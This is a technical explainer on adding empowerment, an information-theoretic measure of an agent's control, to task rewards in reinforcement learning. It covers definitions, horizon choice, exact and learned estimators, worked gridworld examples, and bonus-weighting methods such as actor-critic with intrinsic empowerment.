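# Combining Empowerment with Task Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

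## What empowerment measures and why it is added to a task reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program acting in some environment) learns by trial and error to collect reward. A designer normally writes that reward to describe a task, such as scoring points in a game or making a robot walk as far as possible. Empowerment measures, in units of information, how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next, without reference to any task. Adding it to the task reward gives the agent something to pursue before it has found any task reward, and a reason to avoid places where it can do nothing. However, the two aims can conflict.

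### The task as a decision process

Work on the combination usually starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of a decision problem that unfolds in steps. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. ("Markov" means that this chance depends on the present state and action alone.) After each action the environment pays a task reward $R(s,a)$. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, call such a reward extrinsic, because an expert supplies it for one specific task. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum

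$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Two functions keep track of how well the agent can expect to do. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same thing when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy they obey the Bellman optimality equation:

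$$V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a),\qquad Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s').$$

The value of a state is the reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. For example, in a small map, a room opens onto a corridor two cells long, with the goal in the dead end beyond. The only reward is 1 for entering the goal cell, which ends the episode. With $\gamma=0.9$, the corridor cell next to the goal has value 1, the cell before it 0.9, and the room cell at the corridor's mouth 0.81. An agent that acts greedily with respect to these values reaches the goal.

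### Influence in bits

Empowerment borrows its mathematics from the theory of communication. The entropy $H(Y)$ of a random quantity $Y$ is the average uncertainty about its value, and $H(Y|X)$ is the uncertainty left over for someone who knows $X$. The difference between them is the mutual information,

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y|X).$$

Mutual information is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a sender picks $X$ and a receiver sees $Y$ through a noisy channel with probabilities $p(y|x)$. The mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each signal. The channel's capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of those frequencies can produce: $C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$.

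In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, put an agent in the sender's place. Its actions are the signal, and the reading of its own sensors some steps later is the message received. If the agent can observe the whole state, as Catenacci Volpi and Polani assume in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, the sensor reading is simply the state, and the $h$-step empowerment of state $s$ is

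$$E_h(s)=\max_{p(a^h|s)} I(A^h;\,S_{t+h}\mid S_t=s).$$

Here $A^h$ is a sequence of $h$ actions and $h$ is the horizon. The agent commits to the whole sequence in advance and does not react to what it sees along the way.

Taking the maximum in that formula keeps redundant actions from hiding the agent's influence. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect while one has a different effect. If the agent picks all of them equally often, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats, which suggests almost no influence. The capacity is 0.69 nats, or one bit, because the maximizing distribution puts half its weight on the one action that differs. This matches the agent's two distinct choices.

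### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world the formula collapses into a count, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive in *Empowerment*. Each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the end state: $H(S'|A)=0$. The mutual information is then just $H(S')$, the entropy of the end state. Entropy is highest when all $N$ possible end states are equally likely, and in that case it equals $\log N$. The agent can always bring this about by giving each end state a total probability of $1/N$, shared among the sequences that lead there. So

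$$E_h(s)=\log_2 N_h(s)\ \text{bits},$$

where $N_h(s)$ is the number of distinct states in which an $h$-step sequence from $s$ can end.

The agents in the 2005 experiments lived on a square grid and had five actions: a step in each of four directions, and waiting. A step into a wall leaves the agent where it was, so it has the same outcome as waiting and adds nothing to the count. For one step:

| Cell | Distinct next cells | Empowerment (bits) | Mutual information if all five actions are equally likely (bits) |
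|---|---|---|---|
| Open on all sides | 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Corridor | 3 | 1.58 | 1.37 |
| Dead end | 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

In the dead end, waiting and bumping into any of the three walls all leave the agent in the same cell, so choosing all actions with equal probability understates its control. The values agree with the range of 1 to 2.32 bits that Klyubin and colleagues found for one-step empowerment in a 10 × 10 maze. Over two steps, an agent on open ground can end in any of 13 cells, so its empowerment is 3.70 bits.

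In that maze, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was high roughly where the average walking distance to all the other cells was low. Looking only ten steps ahead was therefore enough to identify the central places of the whole maze. This may not hold in other environments because, as Salge and colleagues point out, the world can change drastically just past the horizon.

The count covers only end states, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows that it can depend on whether the number of steps is odd or even. For example, suppose an agent starts in a hub with two side rooms, each of which leads only back to the hub, and it cannot wait. It can end in two places after one step (1 bit), only at the hub after two (0 bits), and in two places again after three (1 bit), though nothing about its situation has changed. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic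 Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead uses the capacity over the full trajectory, which in a deterministic world counts distinguishable paths and so still gives the hub 1 bit at two steps.

When actions have random outcomes, the number of reachable cells no longer measures empowerment. If every action moves the agent to one of the same hundred cells at random, the agent can reach a hundred cells but has 0 bits of empowerment, because its choice of action doesn't affect where it lands.

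### Two meanings of "maximizing empowerment"

A policy can maximize empowerment in two quite different senses, and published methods differ in which one they reward.

Computing $E(s)$ also yields the action distribution that attains the maximum, which Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) call the capacity-achieving policy in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*. In a deterministic world, this policy reaches every possible end state equally often. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) shows how to construct it by weighting each action sequence by one over the number of sequences that end in the same place. In a corridor, with a horizon of one step, the policy moves forward, moves back or stays put with equal probability, without favoring open ground.

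A capacity-maximizing policy treats $E(s)$ as a reward and moves the agent to states where it is high. The simplest version, which *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses as a comparison, computes the empowerment of every state one step away and moves to the state with the highest value, breaking ties at random. An agent that starts in the corridor and follows this policy goes to the room. Once it is on an open cell, it doesn't need to use any of its options, because waiting there gives a reward of 2.32 bits at every step.

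*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, which is the capacity of a state, from effective empowerment, which is the information that a particular set of behaviours actually transmits. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment. The paper illustrates the difference with a hiker, who can either climb to a peak and stay there, with every trail available, or set off down one trail or another. A system may well need both kinds. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses two policies. One learns a repertoire of distinguishable skills, which gives a lower bound on the empowerment of the state they start from, and the other takes that estimate as its reward. In Crafter, a survival game with tools, enemies and resources to gather, agents using this method without a task reward learned early in training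 to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

A single policy can also combine the two senses. The mutual information between a policy's own actions and the next states is a lower bound on $E(s)$. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that training can push a policy both to bring this mutual information closer to $E(s)$ and to visit states where $E(s)$ is high. The joint objective does this by optimizing the mutual information together with task reward.

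Schneider and colleagues compared the two basic kinds. They trained agents on empowerment alone in a small gridworld, then fine-tuned them on each possible goal location. Both kinds of agent learned the tasks from less data than agents that started from scratch, and the capacity-maximizing agents needed the least. This evidence is useful but limited to one gridworld and one basic learning algorithm, REINFORCE.

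### Reasons for adding it to a task

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a general-purpose drive for an agent with no specific task, and summarized it as the advice "everything else being equal, keep your options open." When there is a task reward, everything else is not equal, so combining the two needs its own justification.

Sparse reward is one reason to add empowerment to a task reward. Aubret and colleagues give the example of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent receives reward only when it finds an object or reaches a room's exit, and either takes a long sequence of specific actions. Ordinary exploration, which mostly means occasionally trying a random action, almost never gets that far. If a reward requires one exact sequence of ten actions with five choices at each step, random play finds it about once in ten million attempts. Until then, every reward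 the agent has seen is zero, so the Bellman equation can only propagate zeros backwards. Empowerment varies from state to state even before the agent finds the goal, so the agent can learn from it immediately.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the empowerment signal is not directed at the task reward. Salge and colleagues state explicitly that they did not design empowerment for exploration, and that an agent in a highly empowered state has no incentive to leave, however little it knows about the rest of the world. The signal should help when the well-connected states lie on the way to the reward, but otherwise it draws the agent elsewhere.

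Empowerment might also help early in training, when the policy is still poor. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, hypothesized that it would steer agents towards decent behaviour at this stage, especially in high-dimensional problems such as simulated robots. Their experiments partly supported this. Early learning improved on three pendulum tasks and on some harder ones, including a four-legged walker and a humanoid. But neither of their two methods consistently beat soft actor-critic, a strong standard algorithm. They suggest this may be because a task can give high rewards in states with low empowerment, in which case the two signals partly conflict.

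The remaining reason to add empowerment is that it prepares an agent for goals that may change. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not, and most people would say it is, even with no bottle in sight. Catenacci Volpi and Polani concede that staying empowered usually reduces reward on the current task, but they expect it to bring a benefit later in settings where goals change often and unexpectedly.

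For worlds with a finite number of states, Ji and colleagues have turned this intuition into a theorem. An agent starts in state $s_0$ with a repertoire of skills $Z$. A reward function then arrives at random, with each state's reward an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and the agent picks whichever skill suits it best. Averaged over all the rewards that might arrive, its return is at least about half of $I(Z;S_+)$, the mutual information in nats between the choice of skill and the future state $S_+$. (The exact factor is $1/(c\sqrt{2\pi})$, where $c$ is a constant of roughly 0.8.)

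However, this lower bound does not rank states by how well they support adaptation. In one of their examples, a state with two separable outcomes has more empowerment than a state with three less separable ones, yet the state with three supports better adaptation. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is equally likely to favour any state. If rewards concentrate on some states, mutual information can be arbitrarily large while the capacity to adapt is close to zero. In continuous worlds, the same can happen with any smooth reward.

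The theorem assumes even-handed rewards, but a designer who has written a task reward already knows that some states count for more than others. The theorem is therefore an argument for keeping options open for the next, unknown task, but gives little reason to do so for the present one.

How much an empowerment bonus interferes with the present task depends on where the goal lies. For a pendulum, a bicycle or a marine vehicle that has to balance upright, Catenacci Volpi and Polani note that maximizing empowerment alone produces much the same behaviour as a natural task reward would. The bonus therefore does little harm on these tasks. But an agent that only maximizes empowerment will not seek out a goal state with low empowerment, which Salge and colleagues call a clear contraindication for using it. The corridor map is an example. As the agent walks from the room towards the goal, its task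 value climbs from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1. Its one-step empowerment falls from 2.32 bits in the room to 1.58 in the corridor, and to 0 when the episode ends, since after that no action has any effect.

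## Choosing and estimating an empowerment signal that suits the task

Before adding empowerment to a reward, a designer has to choose how far ahead to measure it, over which part of the environment, and with which estimator. Each choice can change which states get a larger bonus, and a poor one can give every state the same bonus.

### How far ahead to look

One-step empowerment depends only on the agent's immediate surroundings. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent locked in a cramped room therefore scores the same as one in an open field, as long as it can take one step in every direction.

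In the taxi problem, a standard benchmark, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* maps three-step empowerment over all 500 states. Empowerment rises at the passenger's cell and within two steps of it, because from there the taxi can reach and pick up the passenger within three steps. Farther away, the passenger has no effect on empowerment. A bonus with this horizon would therefore draw the taxi to the passenger only once it was already close.

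A long horizon can instead make empowerment the same in every state. If an agent can reach all 100 cells of a maze within the horizon from any starting cell, its empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits in each of them. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one state to another. Schneider and colleagues mapped empowerment in a gridworld at horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and the 32-step map was almost uniform.

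Their remedy is discounted empowerment, which adds up the empowerment at every horizon and gives the longer ones less weight:

$$E_\lambda(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^k E_{k+1}(s).$$

Here $E_{k+1}$ is the ordinary empowerment over $k+1$ steps, $H$ is the episode length, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. This $\lambda$ is separate from the reward discount $\gamma$.

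For example, an agent in a corridor of five cells can step left, step right or wait. The last column below adds the first four horizons with $\lambda=0.95$.

| Cell | 1 step (bits) | 2 steps (bits) | 3 steps (bits) | 4 steps (bits) | Discounted sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 6.30 |
| Next to the end | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 7.57 |
| Middle | 1.58 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 7.88 |

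One-step empowerment is the same in the middle cell and the cell next to the end, and four-step empowerment is the same in every cell. The discounted sum ranks all three cells. Including longer horizons preserves this ranking, since each one adds the same amount to every cell.

However, those equal amounts make the bonus much larger. Using 100 terms instead of four adds about 37.5 bits to every cell, while the gap between the end and the middle stays at 1.58 bits. A bonus weight β that suited one-step empowerment would be far too large here unless the designer first subtracted a baseline, such as the average over all states.

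In Schneider and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, results depended strongly on the choice of a single fixed horizon but hardly at all on $\lambda$. They saved some tuning by keeping $\lambda$ at 0.95 throughout.

Another way to avoid a fixed horizon is to draw the end point at random. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues measure influence on the state at that end point, where each future step is $\gamma$ times as likely to be chosen as the one before. With $\gamma=0.99$, the end point is about 100 steps away on average. The result is a single mutual information, so it doesn't grow with the number of horizons as the discounted sum does.

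### Which part of the world counts

Empowerment measures influence on what the agent's sensors register, so the choice of sensor matters as much as the horizon. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with one of the 2005 gridworld experiments, in which a box stands in the middle of an open grid. If the agent can push the box but can't sense it, five-step empowerment is the same everywhere. If the agent can also sense the box, empowerment is highest near the box, because two paths to the same cell count as different outcomes if they leave the box in different places. If the box can't be moved, empowerment is lowest near it, because the box only blocks the agent's movement.

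A designer can use this to point the bonus at whatever the task is about. Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, define object empowerment as the agent's influence on one chosen object:

$$E^{O}_h(s)=\max_{p(a^h|s)} I(A^h;\,S^{O}_{t+h}\mid S_t=s),$$

where $S^O$ is the state of that object alone. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of positions into which the agent can bring the object within $h$ steps. The definition also gives a test of whether a tool is useful: object empowerment should be higher with the tool than without it.

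They tested the idea on 10 × 10 grids where an agent has to get a can into a waste bin. The agent has four actions that move its body and four that swing a tool to one side of it. It can push the can by walking into it, but has to walk around the can to change direction. A tool called the picker makes this unnecessary. The agent equips the picker automatically on reaching a neighbouring cell, the can then sticks to it, and one action swings both round. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the can reaches the bin, which gives 0 and ends the episode. All the agents learned with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method that trains a policy together with an estimate of its value. Some also received β times an empowerment measure on top of the task reward.

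In the first experiment, the agent starts in a corridor with the picker outside. The shortest solution takes 15 steps and includes fetching the picker, though this looks like a detour. Averaged over all states, six-step object empowerment is 1.4 bits with the picker and 0.6 bits without. In the second experiment, the agent starts each episode holding either the picker or a broom, which can push the can but not hold it. Episodes were counted until a moving average of the return came within 0.9 of the optimum.

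| Experiment | Agent | Episodes to convergence (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the picker | No bonus | 37,438 ± 3,462 |
| Fetching the picker | Five-step full-state empowerment, β = 0.09 | 31,003 ± 3,803 |
| Fetching the picker | Six-step object empowerment, β = 0.07 | 28,841 ± 2,420 |
| Holding the picker | No bonus | 15,555 ± 419 |
| Holding the picker | Three-step object empowerment, β = 0.08 | 11,672 ± 733 |
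| Holding the broom | No bonus | 52,872 ± 7,742 |
| Holding the broom | Three-step object empowerment, β = 0.08 | 37,658 ± 4,886 |

(The paper's text at one point gives 15,555 episodes for the picker with the bonus. Its table assigns that number to the picker without one, which fits the authors' conclusion that the picker with the bonus was fastest.)

The bonus shortened learning by 17% to 29%. The evidence that object empowerment works better than full-state empowerment is weaker. The two differ by about 2,200 episodes over ten runs each, less than the standard deviation of either. They also used different horizons and weights.

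The agent with the full-state bonus picked up the tool and attached the can sooner, but took longer to learn the whole task. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that it may have struggled with the last part because the bin is in a place with low full-state empowerment.

Choosing the right object helps here only if the horizon is also long enough. One-step object empowerment is 1 bit next to the can and 0 elsewhere, so it would draw the agent straight to the can and past the picker. With six steps, the agent has time to take the picker to the can and move the can, and the highest value next to the picker (4.3 bits) exceeds the highest next to the can (3.6 bits).

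The weights were also small enough that the agent gained nothing by waiting. The highest empowerment on the five-step full-state map is 7 bits, which at β = 0.09 adds 0.63 to the reward per step, less than the step penalty of 1.

However, the comparison doesn't account for the knowledge and computation needed to calculate the bonus. Empowerment was computed by counting outcomes, which requires the true transition rules, and with eight actions there are 262,144 six-step action sequences from each state. The agents without a bonus didn't have these rules. The results therefore show that the signal is useful to an agent that already has it, but not that an agent could learn the signal and still outperform one without the bonus.

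Choosing the object also takes some knowledge of the task. Rasheed and colleagues concede that some tasks may gain nothing from a tool with high object empowerment, since the measure may not count the object states that solve the task. Ji and colleagues make a similar choice in *Scaling Empowered Agents* by measuring empowerment over the agent's inventory in Crafter.

The chosen "object" can also be another agent. Some multi-agent methods add a bonus to the team's reward when one agent's actions change what a teammate does. This can encourage coordination, but it can also reward an agent for getting in a teammate's way, since that changes what the teammate does too.

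### Computing empowerment exactly

Assuming that the agent picks its actions at random understates its control, and the error can grow with the horizon. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* gives an example with three states, one of them a trap. From one of the other two, the agent always has two distinguishable choices, so its empowerment is 0.69 nats at every horizon from one to five steps. If all action sequences are equally likely, the mutual information falls from 0.69 nats at one step to about 0.13 nats at five, because most random sequences end in the trap. At a five-step horizon, a bonus based on random actions would therefore give this state little value.

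The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum. It needs the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of every outcome of every action, where an "action" can also be a whole sequence. It starts with equal probabilities $p(a)$ and then repeats these steps:

1. Work out how likely each outcome is overall: $p(s'|s)=\sum_a p(a)\,p(s'|s,a)$.
2. Score each action by how far its outcomes differ from that average: $d(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\ln\frac{p(s'|s,a)}{p(s'|s)}$.
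3. Multiply each $p(a)$ by $e^{d(a)}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The average score $\sum_a p(a)\,d(a)$ is the current estimate of empowerment in nats. The algorithm stops when the estimate changes by less than a set threshold. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), for example, used a threshold of 10⁻⁶ bits to compute maximum empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

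In a deterministic world, one round is enough. In a gridworld dead end, one of the five actions leads out and the other four keep the agent in place. The actions start out equally likely, so the agent leaves with probability 0.2 and stays with probability 0.8. The action that leads out scores ln(1/0.2), so step 3 multiplies its probability by 5. The others score ln(1/0.8), which multiplies theirs by 1.25. After rescaling, the way out has probability 1/2 and each of the others has 1/8, which gives the correct value of 1 bit.

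Noise makes the calculation longer. Suppose an agent can either wait, which always leaves it in place, or try to move, which works half the time and otherwise leaves it in place.

| Round | Probability of moving | Score of waiting (bits) | Score of moving (bits) | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
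| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Waiting has the more reliable outcome, so the algorithm shifts probability towards it until both actions score the same. At any round, the true capacity lies between the estimate and the highest score, so after two rounds it is between 0.320 and 0.359 bits. This range is a safer guide to the remaining error than the size of the last change. Every action should start above probability zero. Salge and colleagues note that the algorithm only multiplies probabilities, so it can never bring back an action that starts at zero.

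The main obstacle is the number of action sequences. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains that each extra step of horizon multiplies this number by the number of actions. Five actions over ten steps give 9.8 million sequences for each state. One shortcut, which Salge and colleagues call "impoverished empowerment", keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most, extends the search from their end points, and repeats.

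In a noiseless simulation of a physical system with continuous states, practically every action sequence ends in a slightly different state, so every state has the highest possible empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* adds a little random noise to the outcomes so that only differences larger than the noise count. It then approximates empowerment by sampling. The number of operations per round grows with the square of the number of action sequences, so five actions, five steps and 100 samples per sequence require nearly a billion operations per round for one state.

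When the agent also has to learn the transition probabilities, errors in its model carry over into the bonus. The method in the same paper predicts several steps ahead by feeding the average prediction for each step into the next, which tends to understate the uncertainty. According to the paper, the resulting error should be negligible at horizons of three to five steps. At longer horizons, the model would make outcomes look more distinguishable than they are and so overstate empowerment.

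### Estimating it from experience

Most agents that learn from images or control simulated robots need an estimator that works from samples. One approach turns the question around and asks how well an observer could infer the action from its result. The mutual information between action and next state is also the uncertainty about the action before seeing the next state, minus the uncertainty left afterwards. The true probability of an action given its result is usually unknown, so a learned inverse dynamics model $q(a|s,s')$ takes its place:

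$$I(A;S'\mid s)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(a|s,s')}{\pi(a|s)}\right].$$

This is a variational lower bound, which *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* introduced to empowerment research. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) notes that the bound is exact when the model infers as well as the data allow. Estimating the bound requires only records of the agent's actions and what followed, plus the probability its policy gave each action.

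The agent that waits or tries to move shows how a poor model lowers the estimate. When both actions are equally likely, the mutual information is 0.311 bits. Suppose the model correctly infers that the agent tried to move when its position changes, but assigns each action a probability of 1/2 when the agent is still in place, where the correct probability of waiting is 2/3. The estimate is then 0.25 bits, and a model that always assigns 1/2 to each action gives 0 bits. Even the exact mutual information under the agent's own policy is only a lower bound on empowerment, which is 0.322 bits in this state.

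A loose bound is harmful mainly when it is looser in some states than in others. The inverse model is likely to be least accurate where the agent has little experience, which would make the bonus undervalue unfamiliar states and discourage exploration. The bonus also rises as the model improves, even if the agent's control stays the same.

Another option is to learn two forward models, one that predicts the next state from the current state and action and one that predicts it from the current state alone. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) trains both by supervised learning and uses the difference between their log-probabilities as the bonus. Errors in the first model lower this estimate and errors in the second raise it, so it is not a lower bound.

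Contrastive estimators avoid predicting states at all. They train a scoring function $T$ to tell the action that really led to a future state from $N$ other actions drawn for comparison. A common version, InfoNCE, estimates the mutual information as

$$\log(N+1)-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{T_i-T_0}\Big)\right],$$

where $T_0$ is the score of the action that really led to the future state and $T_1,\dots,T_N$ are the scores of the comparison actions. The term after the minus sign is never negative, so the estimate can't exceed $\log(N+1)$. With seven comparison actions the ceiling is 2.08 nats, or 3 bits. Two-step empowerment on open ground is 3.70 bits, so such an estimator couldn't tell open ground from a place with only eight reachable cells. As with too long a horizon, the best states would all look alike.

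The Donsker–Varadhan bound removes this ceiling but has high variance. It subtracts the logarithm of an average of $e^T$ over mismatched pairs, and a few rare pairs with large scores can dominate that average. If the sample misses them, the estimate is much too high. This matters more for a bonus than for a measurement, because an agent that maximizes the bonus will seek out the states where it is overestimated.

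Skill-based estimators replace action sequences with skills, which are policies that react to what happens, each with a label $z$. A classifier predicts the label from the states that a skill reaches, and how well it does so gives a lower bound on empowerment. This suits long horizons because the agent no longer has to consider every action sequence, but it requires training the skills as well as the classifier. The estimate is also capped, because with $K$ equally likely skills the states reached can carry at most $\log K$ nats of information about the label, or 2.71 nats for 15 skills.

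*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these estimators and develops a new one for recorded data. The paper maps empowerment for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and in an arena with a ball. The skill-based estimator, with 15 skills, reached its maximum value almost everywhere. The Donsker–Varadhan estimates were practically unbounded, and a version of InfoNCE also failed. A simpler contrastive method gave a reasonable but noisy map that captured only the broad pattern.

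These results don't settle which estimator is best. Garg and colleagues judged the maps by eye because nobody can compute the true values in these environments. They also had to adapt methods meant for live interaction to a fixed dataset, so the models couldn't correct their errors with fresh data.

With live interaction, skill-based estimation has done better. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues compared their skill-based method with two older methods, the variational bound on action sequences and LatentGCE, which learns a simplified forward model. No agent had a task reward. In the arena, the skill-based agents walked to the centre, where they had the most room to move, while the others barely moved. When only the ball's position counted towards empowerment, the skill-based agents went to the ball. The LatentGCE agents reached it inconsistently and sometimes kicked it into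 a corner, where they could do less with it.

The skill-based method could still produce high empowerment estimates without real control. When empowerment covered all 42 of the robot's and ball's variables, a classifier that took the starting state into account learned to detect tiny perturbations, so the estimate rose even though the behaviour was meaningless. A classifier that treated the starting state less strictly avoided this, but the stricter one worked better in Crafter. Ji and colleagues therefore also tracked measures that don't depend on the estimator, such as the robot's distance from the ball. A designer can do the same before choosing a bonus weight, or test the estimator on a version of the task small enough for the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to compute empowerment exactly.

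## Adding empowerment to the reward as a weighted bonus

The simplest way to combine the two signals is to add the empowerment of the current state to the task reward at every step:

$$r_t=R(s_t,a_t)+\beta E(s_t).$$

If the designer works out $E$ in advance and then leaves it alone, the bonus is a fixed number for each state. As Leibfried and colleagues note, the agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can handle it. The Bellman equation gains one term:

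$$V^*(s)=\beta E(s)+\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V^*(s')\Big].$$

On the map with the room and the two-cell corridor, β = 0.01 per bit gives a bonus of about 0.023 per step in the room and 0.016 in the corridor. With a goal reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the bonus raises the discounted return for walking from the corridor's mouth to the goal from 0.81 to 0.86. Staying in the room forever gives a return of 0.23. The best policy still goes to the goal, though a large enough β would reverse this.

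The value of any policy is its task value plus β times the discounted empowerment it collects, and the policy that maximizes this sum need not maximize task value. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that intrinsic rewards in general may bias the final policy away from the optimal one if they persist. A fixed empowerment bonus persists because it is as large on the thousandth visit to a state as on the first.

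A designer can also pay for the next state, $\beta E(s_{t+1})$, instead of the current one. This usually makes little difference, because

$$\sum_t\gamma^t\beta E(s_{t+1})=\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t\beta E(s_t)-\beta E(s_0)\Big).$$

The agent can't change where it starts, so using the next state's empowerment in the bonus instead of the current state's has the same effect as multiplying β by $1/\gamma$, an increase of about 1% at $\gamma=0.99$. The choice matters more when an episode ends. A terminal state has zero empowerment, but if the code computes the goal cell's empowerment as if the agent could keep moving, a next-state bonus rewards the agent for arriving there (1 bit's worth if the goal is in a dead end), while a current-state bonus doesn't.

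### Actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment

For a simulated robot with continuous states, $E$ can't be tabulated in advance, so Leibfried and colleagues' "actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment" (ACIE) learns it alongside the task. ACIE has two learners that share a replay buffer, which stores past transitions. The main agent, soft actor-critic (SAC), is the only one that acts in the environment. The second learner optimizes only empowerment. It can learn from SAC's experience because its training method is off-policy, meaning that the data may come from a different policy.

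Training repeats these steps:

1. SAC takes an action and stores the state, action, task reward and next state in the buffer.
2. The second learner draws a batch from the buffer and improves a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. For each state in the batch, it samples new actions from its own policy $\pi_e$ and predicts their results with the transition model. It then trains an inverse dynamics model $p(a|s',s)$ on those actions and results. The stored next states are no use here, because they followed from SAC's actions.
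4. It updates $\pi_e$ to increase the discounted sum of mutual information between its actions and the next states.
5. The mutual information that $\pi_e$ achieves in one step from $s_t$ becomes the bonus:

$$b(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_e,\;s'\sim P}\left[\log\frac{p(a|s',s_t)}{\pi_e(a|s_t)}\right].$$

6. SAC learns from $\alpha R(s_t,a_t)+\beta b(s_t)$.

The bonus is this one-step quantity rather than the second learner's long-run value. SAC already sums rewards over time, so using a long-run value would count future empowerment twice.

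The bonus also differs slightly from $E(s)$. The second learner trains $\pi_e$ on the discounted sum, so $\pi_e$ favours actions that lead to better-connected states, even if it transmits less information now. In a corridor, choosing forward, back and wait equally often gives the full 1.58 bits, while heading for the room 60% of the time and splitting the rest evenly gives 1.37 bits. The bonus therefore tends to undervalue states whose neighbours differ a lot in empowerment.

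In exchange, the bonus doesn't depend on SAC's own behavior in the state, so SAC can settle on a single action there without losing any of the bonus.

Leibfried and colleagues set α = 10 and β = 0.1 after initial trials on two tasks, a double pendulum and a running robot, and kept these values for all the others. They also scaled the reward by 10 for SAC without a bonus. Dividing both coefficients by 10, so that α is 1, gives a β of 0.01. They clipped the bonus to between −20 and 20. If they clipped it before multiplying by β, the bonus could add at most 2 per step, equivalent to 0.2 points of the original task reward.

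### When the estimate is still being learned

In theory, the second learner finishes training before the main agent starts. In Leibfried and colleagues' experiments with ACIE, both learn at once. SAC's reward for the same state therefore changes during training, so the problem is no longer an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward.

Improving the inverse dynamics model can disturb learning. Suppose the improvement raises the empowerment estimate by 1 nat in every state, though the agent's control hasn't changed. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=0.01$, every state's value has to rise by $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$, as much as a goal reward of 1. In a task that never ends, the ranking of policies stays the same, but the agent updates the states it visits often first, so for a while these look better than the rest.

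In *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020) describe a related problem. A replay buffer mixes bonuses from different stages of training, and the early ones mean little. Their method stores the transitions but recomputes the bonus with the latest networks whenever it samples a transition. In a task where a robot arm had to lift a sphere, this version needed far less experience than their standard version, which learned only from fresh data.

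The estimator also needs suitable data early in training. A robot arm that moves at random spends most of its time in empty space, where its actions have no effect on the object it is supposed to lift. Nearly all the early data therefore come from states with zero empowerment over the object, and the estimator learns little about other states. To address this, Dai and colleagues add a curiosity reward, which the agent receives when it fails to predict what the object will do. Curiosity gets most of the weight at first, so that the arm touches the object, and the weight later shifts to empowerment.

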